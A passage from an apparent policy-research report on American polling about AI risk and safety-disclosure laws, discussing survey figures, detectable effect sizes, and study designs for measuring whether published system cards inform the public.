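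People were also already very worried. In June, a month before the attack, Verasight found 85 percent concerned about AI systems that humans could no longer control, 87 percent about help with biological or chemical weapons, and 90 percent about large cyberattacks. These figures leave little room for an increase. Verasight offered respondents only three answers, two of which counted as concern, so its figures probably make people look more worried than a finer scale would.

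Comparing results from different pollsters is also difficult. In February, Pew found that about two-thirds of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute, found that 64 percent thought it was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). But nearly a fifth of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure, compared with hardly any of AP-NORC's. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who said "too fast" was roughly three-quarters in February and two-thirds in September. An analyst could report either stability or a fall, depending on whether they counted the unsure.

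Much of the worry is about dangers that the state laws don't cover. According to CBS News (2026), 65 percent of Americans in mid-May expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 78 percent thought AI companies were trying to replace human workers.

### Support for disclosure and other rules

Few adults oppose disclosure. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that in June, 89 percent of adults supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, including 55 percent who supported it strongly. Just as many supported independent review before release. In September, 86 percent told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

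This is good evidence that disclosure laws are popular, although Verasight offered no neutral answer, so some people without an opinion probably chose the agreeable one. It isn't evidence that the laws inform anyone, since people can want restaurants inspected without intending to read the inspectors' reports. Verasight also didn't ask whether people knew that California already required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so many may not have known that they already had part of what they were asking for.

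People may be more interested in disclosures that concern them personally. In the Rutgers survey, 76 percent said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and 77 percent said schools should disclose when it evaluates students. A rejected applicant has a more obvious use for that information than for a card's chapter on cyberattacks.

Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between Annenberg's two waves, an increase of 11.8 points (95 percent confidence interval 6.9 to 16.6). This was the clearest change in any of the repeated surveys, and it had nothing to do with system cards. Among people interviewed both times, opposition rose by 12.5 points, so a change in who answered cannot explain the increase. Over the same months, the share who thought government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which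 could be chance.

Four months was therefore long enough for many people to change their minds about how AI affects their neighbourhood. Data centres bring noise and other nuisances, and residents can object to the centres at council meetings. This shift fits the earlier evidence that people pay attention when they have a personal stake and a chance to take part.

### Factual knowledge

Only the Rutgers survey tested factual knowledge. Between 5 July and 1 August 2026, its researchers asked 5,154 adults to judge whether each of 12 statements about AI was accurate. The average score was 48 percent.

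Someone who flipped a coin for every statement would average 50 percent, so the correction for guessing described earlier puts the score just below zero. Perhaps many people skipped statements or said they didn't know, and the researchers counted those responses as wrong. Otherwise, some statements must match popular misconceptions. Either way, the score doesn't mean that Americans know about half of what there is to know.

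Respondents' confidence was much higher than their test scores. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50 percent in late 2024. Among daily users, 82 percent said so, but they averaged 49 percent on the test. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found no such growth over a shorter period. In April 2025, 47 percent felt they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI, compared with 45 percent in March 2026.

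Rutgers describes its test only as statements about AI, so one or two of them may have touched on safety. With that possible exception, none of these surveys tested knowledge of a fact from a system card, a safety framework or an incident report. None asked what Anthropic had concluded about Mythos and biological weapons, or what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. In July and August, the research firm Engagious told focus groups of conservatives and liberals about the Hugging Face attack and recorded their reactions, according to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Those reactions don't show whether participants had already heard about the attack.

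The Rutgers researchers could partly fill this gap by adding a few statements about disclosed facts to their next survey wave. Since their first wave, in autumn 2024, they have found that people with higher incomes and more education know more about AI, as Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* reports. The new statements could also show whether disclosure widens this difference in knowledge. Because the online sample was not drawn at random, changes between waves would be more reliable than the level of knowledge measured in any one wave.

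### How large a change these polls could detect

Annenberg's flat awareness figure could mean that nothing changed, or that the change was too small to see. The standard error, which measures how much a result varies by chance, tells the two apart. For the change between two separate samples it is:

standard error = √[p(1 − p) × D × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the share of people giving an answer, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two samples. D is the design effect, the loss of precision that comes from weighting a sample to match the population. Annenberg's was 1.67, which makes 1,320 interviews about as informative as 790 from a perfect random sample. Chance matters most when p is a half:

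√[0.25 × 1.67 × (1/1,330 + 1/1,320)] ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 points

An observed change is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or 4.9 points. A real change of 4.9 points would still fall short of significance about half the time, because chance is as likely to shrink the observed change as to enlarge it. A real change has to be 2.8 standard errors, or about 7 points, to be detected four times out of five, which is the usual standard.

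Interviewing the same people twice helps, because a person who is unusually well informed in March is usually well informed in July too, and these lasting differences cancel out. If r is the correlation between people's two answers, the standard error shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r). For Annenberg's question on how much people had heard, r was 0.56:

7 points × √(1 − 0.56) ≈ 4.6 points

Allowing for the few people who dropped out, the smallest change the panel could reliably detect is about 5 points. Annenberg's published margins for the data-centre question imply almost the same limits, 6.9 points for separate samples and 5.1 for the panel. The limits are somewhat lower for percentages far from 50, such as 78.

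The Mythos card could therefore have raised awareness by two or three percentage points without the Annenberg survey detecting it. In the hypothetical chain of premises at the start, one adult in forty, or 2.5 percentage points, ended up better informed. Two separate samples would need about 10,000 people each to reliably detect a change of that size on a question that half of people answer correctly. Anthropic's survey is large enough, and repeating it at the same size with a similar design effect could detect changes of about 1 point.

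Asking an open question would help more than a bigger sample, because open questions suit obscure facts. If the share of people who can name the organisation that tested a certain model rose from 0.5 to 3 percent, pollsters would probably detect the change with two separate samples of 1,300 people each, which are large enough to reliably detect a rise of about 2 points. Existing polls are therefore large enough to show whether a small minority learned a disclosed fact, but pollsters did not ask the question.

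### Why comparing states fails

Economists often study a state law by comparing that state with others. If smoking falls in a state that raises its tobacco tax and stays level next door, the tax probably worked. The calculation subtracts one change from the other:

effect = (change in California) − (change in other states)

That works only if the law doesn't affect what people in other states know. But SB 53 requires developers to post their documents online, where people in any state can read them, and national news organisations report on them across the country. Suppose the law raised the share of people who knew a certain test result from 2 to 6 percent in every state. The formula would give 4 − 4 = 0, and a researcher might conclude that the law had no effect even though it had tripled the share of people who knew the result.

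New York's law won't solve this problem when it takes effect in January 2027, because developers will post its required documents online too. Comparing Americans with Europeans wouldn't solve it either, since Europeans can read the same cards.

A difference between states could still appear if Californian newspapers covered the law more heavily than others did. That difference would reflect only the extra coverage and would leave out anything Californians and Texans had both learned. The samples are also too small. Californians are about 12 percent of American adults, so a poll of 1,300 includes roughly 150 of them. With Annenberg's design effect, researchers could reliably detect a difference between the change in California and the change elsewhere only if it were at least about 22 points.

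### Designs that could work

Researchers can randomly assign people to read either a news story about a system card or an unrelated story, as in the test proposed earlier, although they can't randomly assign disclosure laws. Ordinary polls already include simple experiments like this. In June, Verasight asked half its sample about a senator's plan to give the public a share of AI companies, and asked the other half the same question with Bernie Sanders's name attached. Support was 69 percent without the name and 64 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

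Such an experiment measures how much people learn from a story they are shown, but not how many would have seen it otherwise. If the story raised the share of correct answers by 20 percentage points but only one adult in ten would normally see it, the gain across the whole public would be 2 points. To measure both at once, researchers could offer a plain summary of each new card to a random half of the country's local newsrooms, then survey people in the areas served by all of them. Some editors would ignore the summary, as they would in real life. The results would show the effect of better publicity for disclosures, which is useful to know but not quite the effect of the law.

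A polling firm could also interview 200 people a day for two weeks before a major release and two weeks after it, asking about a result that appears in the new card. Nobody outside the company and its testers can know the answer beforehand, so responses from the first two weeks would show how often people guess correctly. Slow trends, such as the spread of AI at work, would have little effect over a month. Release dates are rarely public in advance, so the firm would have to poll continuously or get the date from the developer. It would also need to ask about facts that the company's advertising leaves out, because the advertising starts on the day the card is released.

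Other news can still interfere, as it did in September. Comparing disclosed facts with similar undisclosed ones deals with much of this problem. Suppose researchers ask about several test results that appear in a card and several equally dramatic ones that the company kept to itself. These figures are invented:

| Facts | Correct before the release | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in the card | 4% | 12% | +8 points |
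| Not published | 4% | 7% | +3 points |

People can't have learned the unpublished results, so the 3 points must come from something else, perhaps a scandal that made everyone guess the more alarming answer. Subtracting them from the 8 points that an ordinary before-and-after poll would have shown leaves 5 points as the estimated effect of publication.

This is difficult because researchers need to know the unpublished answers. A developer might share them in confidence, or researchers could record what people believe now and score their answers if a lawsuit or investigation later reveals the facts. The published and unpublished facts must cover similar subjects and be equally flattering to the company. Companies prefer to publish flattering results, so people who trust a company would otherwise do better on the published facts without having read them.

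All three designs measure what people learn from disclosure, including voluntary disclosure from before the law. To isolate the law's effect, researchers need facts that nobody would have published without it. California's first annual summary of critical safety incidents, due in 2027, will supply one. Pollsters could ask people how many incident reports the state received in 2026, once before the summary comes out and again a month after. They should run the first poll in December 2026, since the state may publish the summary at any time from 1 January.
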